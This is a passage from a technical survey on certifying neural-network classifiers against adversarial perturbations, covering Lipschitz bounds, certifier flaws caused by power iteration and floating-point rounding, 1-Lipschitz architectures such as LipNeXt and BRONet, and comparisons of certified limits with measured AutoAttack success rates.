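A bound that only has to hold near one input can use more information about which neurons are on. The usual tool is bound propagation, which starts from a region of inputs, such as all images within ε of a photograph, and computes limits on each layer's outputs from the limits on the previous layer's. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this for ℓ2 regions, finding a lower bound on any weighted sum of each layer's outputs. At the last layer, one such sum is the correct class's score minus a rival's. If its lower bound is positive, no attack within the region can make that rival win, and proving this requires no Lipschitz constant.

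The same limits can also produce a local Lipschitz constant. The slope of a neuron's ReLU is 1 if its input stays positive throughout the region and 0 if its input stays negative. Only a neuron whose input might change sign needs the full range from 0 to 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives each neuron its own range of slopes and then applies a layer-by-layer version of LipSDP. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on inputs between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the bound falls from 2 to the true value of 1. In larger regions, more neurons might switch, and the advantage over a global bound shrinks.

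Using a local Lipschitz constant instead of a global one can greatly increase the certified distance. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) compared the two using ℓ2 distances for sample images. On an MNIST network, the local constant raised the certified distance from 0.00051 to 0.052, a factor of about 100. On a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the distance from 0.00039 to 0.0042, a factor of about 11.

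### Attention has no global constant

All these methods assume that each layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, contain attention layers, which do not have one. A transformer represents an input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, each with its own vector. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights depend exponentially on dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the vectors and their weights. Brau and colleagues explain that the layer's slope therefore has no upper limit.

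A small example shows why dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. The tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and the layer's own weights are all 1. The first token's dot product with each of the three is 0, so its output is their plain average, which is 0. Raising the first token slightly shifts weight towards s and away from −s, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. This slope is 67 when s is 10 and about 6,667 when s is 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

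If the tokens cannot exceed some fixed size, the slope has a maximum. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they apply a Lipschitz argument to an image transformer, since the constant is finite within any bounded ball around an input. Pixel values between 0 and 1 also keep the tokens bounded, so an image transformer can have a finite constant over all valid images, though it may be too large to certify anything. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

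### Estimates from sampled slopes

When safe bounds are too loose to be useful, one alternative is to estimate the constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* proposed a method called CLEVER, which samples many random points near an image and computes the slope of the predicted class's lead over a rival at each one. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. The CLEVER score is the image's lead divided by that slope, and it estimates the distance within which the image is safe.

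The estimate can be too low if the steepest part of the neighbourhood is small. Suppose a score has a slope of 1 over 99.9% of the neighbourhood and a slope of 1,000 over the rest. A sample of 1,000 random points misses the steep part about 37% of the time. Every sampled slope is then 1, so no statistical extrapolation from the sample would reveal the steep part.

Trained networks do have steep parts this small. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) examined AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, at 500 photographs and found that the local constant was large only in a small neighbourhood of each one. An empirical estimate of the global constant was about a thousand times smaller than the largest local constant, and a certificate based on it would have given radii at least a thousand times too large.

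Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER, like testing with imperfect attacks, can overstate the perturbation needed to fool a network. A security guarantee needs a distance that is certainly not too large, and CLEVER only estimates one. The paper showed that CLEVER overstates the safe distance for networks with gradient masking, meaning that their slopes at typical points give little information about how the scores change farther away. For example, a network might round every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image, which makes its score flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. All the sampled slopes are then zero, which wrongly suggests that no perturbation of any size could change the answer.

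*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply from CLEVER's developers, explains that the method takes slopes from the network's raw scores, so a final step that squeezes the scores into probabilities cannot flatten the slopes. CLEVER also samples many random points, which makes it likely that some fall outside a masked region. The paper concedes that layers such as the staircase remain a concern, because the usual software cannot compute their slopes. The reply gives reasons to trust CLEVER as an estimate on many networks, but sampling that is only likely to escape a masked region does not guarantee the lower bound Goodfellow demanded. The same demand applies to any certificate that takes its constant from CLEVER, including one for Gaussian mixtures discussed later.

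Zhang and colleagues measured how often a sampled constant is too small. They built a detector that refuses to answer when an input looks like an attack. An attacker with a budget of ε can push an image only a short way past the decision boundary, so the margin of the adversarial example plus the margin of the original image is at most √2·L·ε. With a valid L, the detector can use this inequality to refuse every successful attack within the budget, though it also refuses some clean images. For ordinary pretrained networks, they replaced L with an estimate from a few points near the input. They then checked whether each estimate was large enough for the proof to hold, using the original images, which a deployed detector would not have.

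On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the estimate was large enough for the proof to apply to 62% to 82% of the successful attacks. When the attacker adapted to the detector, the share fell to between 3% and 31%, depending on the budget and the version of the detector. The detector still refused all of these adaptive attacks, although the proof did not apply to most of them. Taking the largest of several estimates raised the share to between 68% and 99.5%, but the detector then refused more clean images.

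### Norms that come out too small

Even the product bound can be too small if software underestimates the layers' spectral norms. The common way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration, which starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW (Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged), and reports the factor by which W stretches the result. Each multiplication turns the vector closer to the direction that W stretches most. As Tobler and colleagues point out, the estimate approaches the spectral norm from below. The spectral norm is the largest stretching factor, so no vector's factor can exceed it, and stopping early gives a value that is too small. With an unlucky starting vector, even more iterations don't help. For diag(3, 0.1), starting from (0, 1) gives 0.1 at every step instead of 3.

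Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It uses two facts: the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and the spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W. The method replaces W with WᵀW several times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and undoes the squaring with the same number of square roots. Each round makes the largest stretching factor dominate the others, which brings the two norms closer together. For the matrix diag(3, 2.9), whose spectral norm is 3, the two methods give these values, with power iteration starting from (1, 1):

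| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.950 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 2.954 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 2.957 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 2.960 | 3.09 |

Power iteration gives closer estimates throughout, but only the values in the right-hand column are safe to use in a certificate. Small underestimates also compound across layers. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 2% too low, the product is a third too low and the certified radius is 50% too large.

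Tobler and colleagues found three further flaws in the published code of the GloRo certifier, which uses power iteration. The most damaging was in the step that rescales the vector after each multiplication. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. When the weights are very small, the vector's true length is far below 10⁻⁹, so the vector and the estimated norm shrink at every step.

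To exploit this, the researchers trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. The researchers nevertheless found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the images certified as robust, out of 10,000 in the test set. The reported accuracy implies an attack success rate of at most 0.03%, but the attacks show that the true rate is at least 86%, even if the 8,682 include all 155 images that the network misclassified before any attack.

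The second flaw was in how the code compared scores. If all the classes had equal scores, the code certified the input at any budget, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who can read the weights can search for such inputs, and the researchers found them for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The third flaw was a rounding error that made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for extremely small weights and certify every input.

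Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved with the program verifier Dafny that its code certifies only robust inputs. On three networks trained with GloRo, it certified between 0.02 and 0.30 percentage points fewer test images than the original code. The original code's errors were therefore small on networks that nobody had tampered with. But the exact arithmetic was slow, and computing the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

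### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof assumes the network computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. The deployed network therefore has no Lipschitz constant, even if the exact-arithmetic version has one.

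Although the product bound overstates L, its slack does not always absorb such tiny errors. Murray tested this on the three networks from the Dafny study, running them in float32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. A search near the decision boundary found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the usual budgets, attacks on the certified test images found no false certificates.

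An attacker who supplies the weights can make rounding errors large enough to produce false certificates. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. In float32, the large numbers magnify the rounding errors about a million times. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. For 24 of those, an attack found an ordinary 8-bit image within the budget that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images).

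The repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the idealized network and sets aside an allowance for rounding. Let L now be the constant for the predicted class's lead over a given rival, so no factor of √2 is needed. The new check certifies the input if, for every rival,

lead − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the input, and E₂ bounds it anywhere within the budget. Murray computed both by following the worst possible rounding error through the layers, and verified the theory in the proof assistant Rocq. The new check rejected every false certificate found earlier.

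A stricter check certifies fewer inputs. If the network's owner can also run it in float64, a format with about 16 significant digits, measurements from that run can replace some of the worst-case assumptions and recover part of the loss. Dividing Murray's certified accuracies by clean accuracy gives these upper limits on the attack success rate:

| Test set | ℓ2 budget | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With float64 measurements |
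|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 10.7% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 37.7% | 70.6% | 52.3% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 12.8% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 9.3% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 14.8% | 18.3% | 16.2% |

The rounding allowance affects CIFAR-10 by far the most. It grows with the length of the input vector, whereas the Lipschitz allowance L·ε grows with the budget, and CIFAR-10 has long input vectors and a small budget. On average, the rounding allowance was 1.09 times the Lipschitz allowance for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.08 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same architecture.

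The repaired certifier also computes the CIFAR-10 norms in 19.5 seconds, down from many hours for its predecessor, because it runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven limit on the rounding error. After that, each input takes a few milliseconds. ERAN, a bound-propagation tool that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks when run in float32 as supplied, even though it had a smaller region to check.

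The method needs more precision than float16 provides. In this 16-bit format, which has about three significant digits, the rounding allowance is so large that the new check certified no inputs.

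## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

The product of the layers' norms is a loose bound on an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant because each layer's direction of greatest stretch rarely lines up with the next layer's. Designers can remove most of this looseness by making every layer preserve lengths. The product is then 1 at any depth, and the network can be trained mainly to produce large margins.

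### Layers and activations that preserve length

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so a layer that multiplies its input by W preserves the distance between any two inputs.

Limiting only the spectral norm also makes a layer 1-Lipschitz, but several such layers together can have a Lipschitz constant far below 1. Dividing diag(3, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3) from the earlier example by their norms gives two 1-Lipschitz layers that together shrink every vector by a factor of 30. The bound of 1 is still valid, but it gives certified radii 30 times smaller than the true constant would. Shrinking also weakens the gradients used in training. For this reason, *LipSSD* (2026), a 1-Lipschitz object detector, keeps all of a layer's stretching factors close to 1, including the smallest.

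Some early designs added a penalty to the training loss for weights that were not orthogonal. As Brau and colleagues explain, a few steps of this bring the weights close to orthogonality without guaranteeing it. Most later designs compute W from unconstrained parameters, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. BRONet, the network introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses

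W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and training adjusts V freely. The formula splits a vector into a part that lies in the span of V's columns and a part perpendicular to it, and reverses the first. Reversing one of two perpendicular parts leaves the total length unchanged.

Formulas that depend on an infinite series or on repeated approximation are riskier. BRONet's developers note that SOC, an orthogonal convolution computed from a truncated series, can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. In their tests, LOT, which approximates a matrix square root, lost orthogonality with some starting weights. A certificate that assumes L = 1 would then be unsound.

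ReLU can also shrink the distance between hidden vectors. If two vectors differ only in entries that are negative in both, ReLU makes them identical. 1-Lipschitz networks usually use MaxMin instead, which takes the entries in pairs and outputs the larger of each pair, then the smaller. For example, it turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), which keeps both values.

Other standard components also need replacing. An ordinary residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which can double the distance between two inputs even if the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Batch normalization, which rescales values by their spread over a batch of images, removes all control of the constant. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) supplies substitutes for both. Its main orthogonal convolution takes at most 13% longer than an ordinary one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

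### How LipNeXt works

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a 1-Lipschitz image classifier with up to two billion parameters. It uses neither attention, which has no global constant, nor convolutions, which are expensive to make orthogonal. Inside the network, an image is a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers called channels. Each block of the network transforms this grid X as follows:

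1. Add a learned number p to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one-sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. Values that leave the grid at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which undoes R, and then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant vector b.
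5. Apply β-Abs, which replaces the first three-quarters of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the rest alone.

A block computes β-Abs(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b), where S is the shift. Adding p or b doesn't change the distance between two grids. The matrices also preserve distances, as does the shift, because it only rearranges numbers. Taking absolute values never increases distances. Each block is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and so is a stack of 32 blocks. The final pooling step, which reduces each channel to its ℓ2 norm over all positions, is also 1-Lipschitz.

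The shift replaces the convolution that would normally combine neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Averaging neighbours would turn stripes of +1 and −1 into a uniform zero, making the striped image indistinguishable from a blank one. On CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, because information could no longer move between positions before the pooling. Accuracy was 79.0% when every channel was shifted, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

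β-Abs has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. If it acts on half of the channels, it can reproduce MaxMin exactly with the help of a rotation before and after. The three-quarters version did slightly better than MaxMin, by 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of certified accuracy.

An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to the weights, which destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. What remains corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The optimizer then multiplies the weights by

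exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

This matrix is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In two dimensions, it is a rotation by a small angle.

Computing the full series at every step would be slow, so LipNeXt cuts it short when A is small. With a rotation angle of 0.01, stopping at I + A would stretch lengths by a factor of 1.00005 per step, or about 148 over 100,000 steps. Including A²/2 reduces the stretch to about one part in 800 million per step. LipNeXt uses more terms for larger updates, and after each pass through the training data it resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Without the reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

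A small change to the image keeps its full size through every block. Some of it can still vanish in the pooling step or move all the scores together, so the certificate is a lower bound on the true distance. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt saves computation by training at reduced precision, so whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic and do not include Murray's allowance for rounding.

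### Losses that enlarge margins

A 1-Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy can have margins close to zero and certify almost nothing. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. An ordinary network can lower this loss by scaling up its scores, which does not increase the certified radius, but a network with L fixed at 1 cannot.

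The loss can target a particular radius by subtracting an offset from the correct class's score before computing the probabilities. A typical offset is √2·L·ε, or 0.20 for a 1-Lipschitz network at ε = 36/255. An image with a margin of 0.15 is then treated as misclassified, and training keeps increasing the margin until it exceeds the certification threshold. The loss also divides the scores by a number called the temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy. LipNeXt trains with EMMA, a variant that sets the offset for each image based on the rival classes' scores.

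A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge every margin at once. BRONet's developers proved a lower bound on a margin-based training loss that rises as the set of functions the network can represent becomes less flexible, and a small L limits that flexibility. They concluded that training should stop trying to enlarge margins that are already large enough. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset, so an image influences training less as its margin grows. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. An earlier loss that rewarded large margins without limit reached 0.275, with more variation between images. On ImageNet, changing only the loss raised certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6% and clean accuracy by half a point.

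### Certified results

The table gives limits on attack success, calculated from the published accuracies as 1 − certified accuracy / clean accuracy. "Generated images" means that the training set also included synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Test set | ℓ2 budget | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack success, at most |
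|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 20.3% |
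| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 27.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.0% | 22.4% | 45.4% |

LipNeXt's certified accuracies at ε = 36/255 appear to be the highest so far for networks with deterministic Lipschitz certificates. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. For the 512-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10, the upper bound on attack success rises from 11.9% at 36/255 to 26.0% at 72/255 and 39.8% at 108/255.

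Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model on ImageNet for each of the two budgets, with a maximum training radius of 1.5 times the test radius, so no single network in the table has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at ε = 1. A user has to choose a budget before training, and the clean accuracy of the model trained for the larger budget is 16 points lower.

A network with a smaller upper bound on attack success is not necessarily better, because the bound covers only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, BRONet has the smaller bound, but LipNeXt certifies more images. The effect is stronger on ImageNet at ε = 1, where an older network, LiResNet, has 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy. Its attack success rate is at most 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for LipNeXt, but LipNeXt certifies more than 1.5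 times as many images.

The best design also depends on the perturbation budget. AOL, a 2022 network with almost orthogonal layers, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, compared with 43.3% for the LipNeXt trained without generated images. AOL's clean accuracy is lower, at 71.6% compared with 85.0% for that LipNeXt.

On ImageNet at ε = 36/255, LipNeXt beats BRONet by only half a percentage point, with 23 times as many parameters, though BRONet was trained with generated images. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1, Hu and colleagues found that quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling its depth from 64 to 128 blocks did not improve it.

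Randomized smoothing gives higher certified accuracy at the smaller perturbation radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. The guarantee is probabilistic, and certification takes 2,000 runs of the network per image.

### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

Rescaling a network's scores can shrink its Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions, so a small constant alone does not reduce accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether a network can be accurate and also have useful certified radii.

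*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* objected in 2018 that ReLU networks with norm-limited layers cannot represent functions as simple as |x|. Scaling both layers of the earlier formula, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), down to norm 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which halves every certified radius.

Adding layers cannot make the network represent |x| exactly. For the output to have a slope of size 1, a small change in x must pass through every layer at full size, so every neuron that carries part of the change must be on. If this holds across a range of x that includes zero, none of those neurons switches within the range, and the output there is a straight line. It therefore cannot match |x|, which has a corner at zero.

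The limitation applies to plain stacks of ReLU layers, and later designs avoid it. β-Abs computes |x| in a single step. ReLU can do so as well with a suitable residual connection, since x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x| and has a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues review two more general theorems:

- Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved that networks with GroupSort, which extends MaxMin to larger groups, can approximate any Lipschitz function. Their proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2.
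- Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region.

A single output is enough for two classes, but it is still unknown whether such approximation works for several outputs. The theorems also do not establish whether training finds a good approximation.

Another objection is that the classes may lie too close together for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the distances between images in standard datasets and found the classes well separated at the usual attack budgets. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, add that people classify most of these images accurately and are not fooled by small perturbations, so a robust and accurate classifier must exist. This is strong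 evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict at small budgets, but such a classifier may still not be learnable from 50,000 images.

In practice, training trades accuracy for robustness. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255. The other gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy, which limits attack success to 19.7%. The architecture could therefore reach ordinary accuracy, and the 16-point drop came from training for larger margins.

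Chiron and colleagues likewise found that, with the same training scheme, a network limited to L = 1 was much less accurate than one limited to L = 32. Dividing the scores by a temperature has the same effect on the loss as dividing L by it, so a low L makes training favour large margins over fitting difficult images. Their method, LiST, adjusts L after each pass through the training data, lowering it if the network is overconfident and raising it if the network is underconfident, until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. This sets a balance between large margins and accuracy but doesn't remove the trade-off between them.

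### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns the number of parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. For n training examples with d numbers each and a model with p parameters, it gives, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

Keeping L at a moderate size therefore takes on the order of n·d parameters, many more than fitting the data without any limit on L. The theorem makes three assumptions:

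- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise would let any function predict new ones.
- The inputs, scaled to a typical length of about 1, are isoperimetric. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian data.
- The model's parameters have limited size, and its output varies smoothly with them.

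The proof estimates the probability that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n noisy labels. Because such a function barely varies over isoperimetric data, this probability is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to be likely to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

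For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, between the parameter counts of BRONet and the larger LipNeXt networks. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 193 billion, roughly 96 times the parameter count of the largest LipNeXt. The formula would give L of about 10 for that network, but this is not a prediction of its actual constant, because the formula omits constant factors and photographs may not be isoperimetric. The law also assumes that the network fits noise in the training labels, and nothing suggests that LipNeXt, which classifies only 57% of ImageNet test images correctly, does so. Even a network with enough parameters can be vulnerable to attack, because the law gives only a necessary condition for robustness.

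*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wu and colleagues later extended Bubeck and Sellke's result to any data distribution within a bounded region. In this version, the lower bound on L grows like n^(1/d), which is extremely slow in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, 50,000^(1/3,072) is about 1.004, so the bound barely constrains L for images. Both versions concern the fit to the training set, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection with robustness on new data as an open problem.

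### More training data

Existing 1-Lipschitz networks already fit their training images robustly. Prach and Lampert trained one that certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at ε = 1, about seven times the usual perturbation size, but it did much worse on test images. At this dataset size, the difficulty is generalizing to new images, and more capacity alone would not solve it.

They also proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their construction, every coordinate of an input except the last is +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right without an attack, but an attacker with a budget of δ can set that coordinate to zero. A classifier that looks up the label in the table is robust to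 any perturbation smaller than 1, but a learning method must see nearly every combination to learn the table. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates and therefore about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, and any learning method can only guess the rest, which keeps its average robust accuracy below 51%.

CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same problem. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the top 512 directions left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached 85% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified 9%. Much of the information that ordinary classifiers use is therefore faint enough for an attack to erase. The top 16 directions contain 72% of the variation, but they generalize poorly. A 1-Lipschitz network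 trained on them certified 64% of the training images and 31% of the test images.

In training runs on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation held fixed, each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at ε = 36/255. Adding computation without new data helped much less. Gains cannot continue at that rate because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on MNIST certified accuracy had already levelled off as the data grew.

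Generated images bring smaller gains. Adding 4 million of them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3%, or about 1.2 points for each of the slightly more than six doublings of the training set. Prach and Lampert saw a similar slowdown in their own networks and suggest that it comes from the lower quality of generated images and the fixed size of the models. Hu and colleagues found that data and model size have to grow together. When they enlarged LipNeXt further using only the original CIFAR images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. Adding generated images reversed the fall.

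## Certified limits compared with measured attack success

The upper limits on attack success in the last section come from proofs alone. Attacking the same networks with the same perturbation budgets gives lower limits. It also shows how many images are undecided, meaning they have neither a successful attack nor a certificate.

### One network at one budget

CPL XL is a 1-Lipschitz network from 2022 with 236 million parameters. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists its results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The network classifies 78.5% of the test images correctly without an attack and 71.3% correctly under AutoAttack. Its certificates guarantee correct classification for 64.4% of the images at this budget.

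For the 10,000 test images, this means 7,850 correct answers, 6,440 certificates and 7,130 survivors. AutoAttack therefore broke 720 correctly classified images, and another 690 are undecided. The true attack success rate on these images lies between

720 / 7,850 = 9.2% and (720 + 690) / 7,850 = 18.0%.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and, whenever a step exceeds the perturbation budget, moves the image back to the nearest point within it. Both set their own step sizes, but one tries to increase cross-entropy and the other a ratio of score differences that stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square, needs only the network's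 outputs, so it can succeed even where gradients are uninformative. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help.

### Other matched results

The table repeats the calculation for other networks at the same budget. CHORD LiResNet is a 2024 network trained with generated images. BRONet-M, a smaller version of BRONet trained without generated images, comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Tiny-ImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

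| Test set | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy after AutoAttack | True attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CPL XL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 71.3% | 9.2% to 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 87.0% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 5.4% to 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet-M | 81.1% | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% to 13.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CHORD LiResNet | 62.1% | 50.1% | 55.5% | 10.6% to 19.3% |
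| CIFAR-100 | BRONet-M | 54.3% | 40.0% | 47.3% | 12.9% to 26.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | 48.4% | 37.0% | 42.9% | 11.4% to 23.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet-M | 41.0% | 29.2% | 36.3% | 11.5% to 28.8% |

For the two networks tested on all three datasets, the range between measured attack success and the certified limit is narrowest on CIFAR-10 and widest on Tiny-ImageNet. Even narrow ranges may not show which of two networks is harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, CHORD LiResNet probably has a lower true attack success rate than CPL XL, but their ranges overlap between 9.2% and 10.2%.

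A narrow range can also result from a faulty certificate. Menon and colleagues' LipShiFT network has 71.8% clean accuracy, 63.2% certified accuracy and 65.0% accuracy after AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its attack success rate is therefore between 9.5% and 12.0%, a narrower range than any in the table.

LipShiFT's certificate multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1 minus the dropout rate, which is the share of neurons that training switches off at random. At test time all the neurons are on, and PyTorch's standard dropout layers do not scale down their outputs. If LipShiFT uses those layers, nothing in the network justifies the smaller constant, and a dropout rate of 0.5 would double every certified radius without making any image safer. When Menon and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1 to 0.6, the highest rate gave the best certified accuracy and the worst clean accuracy, which they attribute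 to this rescaling. The AutoAttack results do not reveal the problem, because more images survived the attack than the certificates covered.

### Larger budgets

The range widens as the budget grows. BRONet-M's developers ran AutoAttack at three ℓ2 budgets, and the results give these ranges for the true attack success rate:

| ℓ2 budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 6.2% to 13.8% | 12.9% to 26.3% | 11.5% to 28.8% |
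| 72/255 | 14.1% to 31.8% | 24.5% to 47.1% | 22.7% to 52.0% |
| 108/255 | 22.8% to 50.2% | 34.6% to 64.3% | 32.9% to 70.0% |

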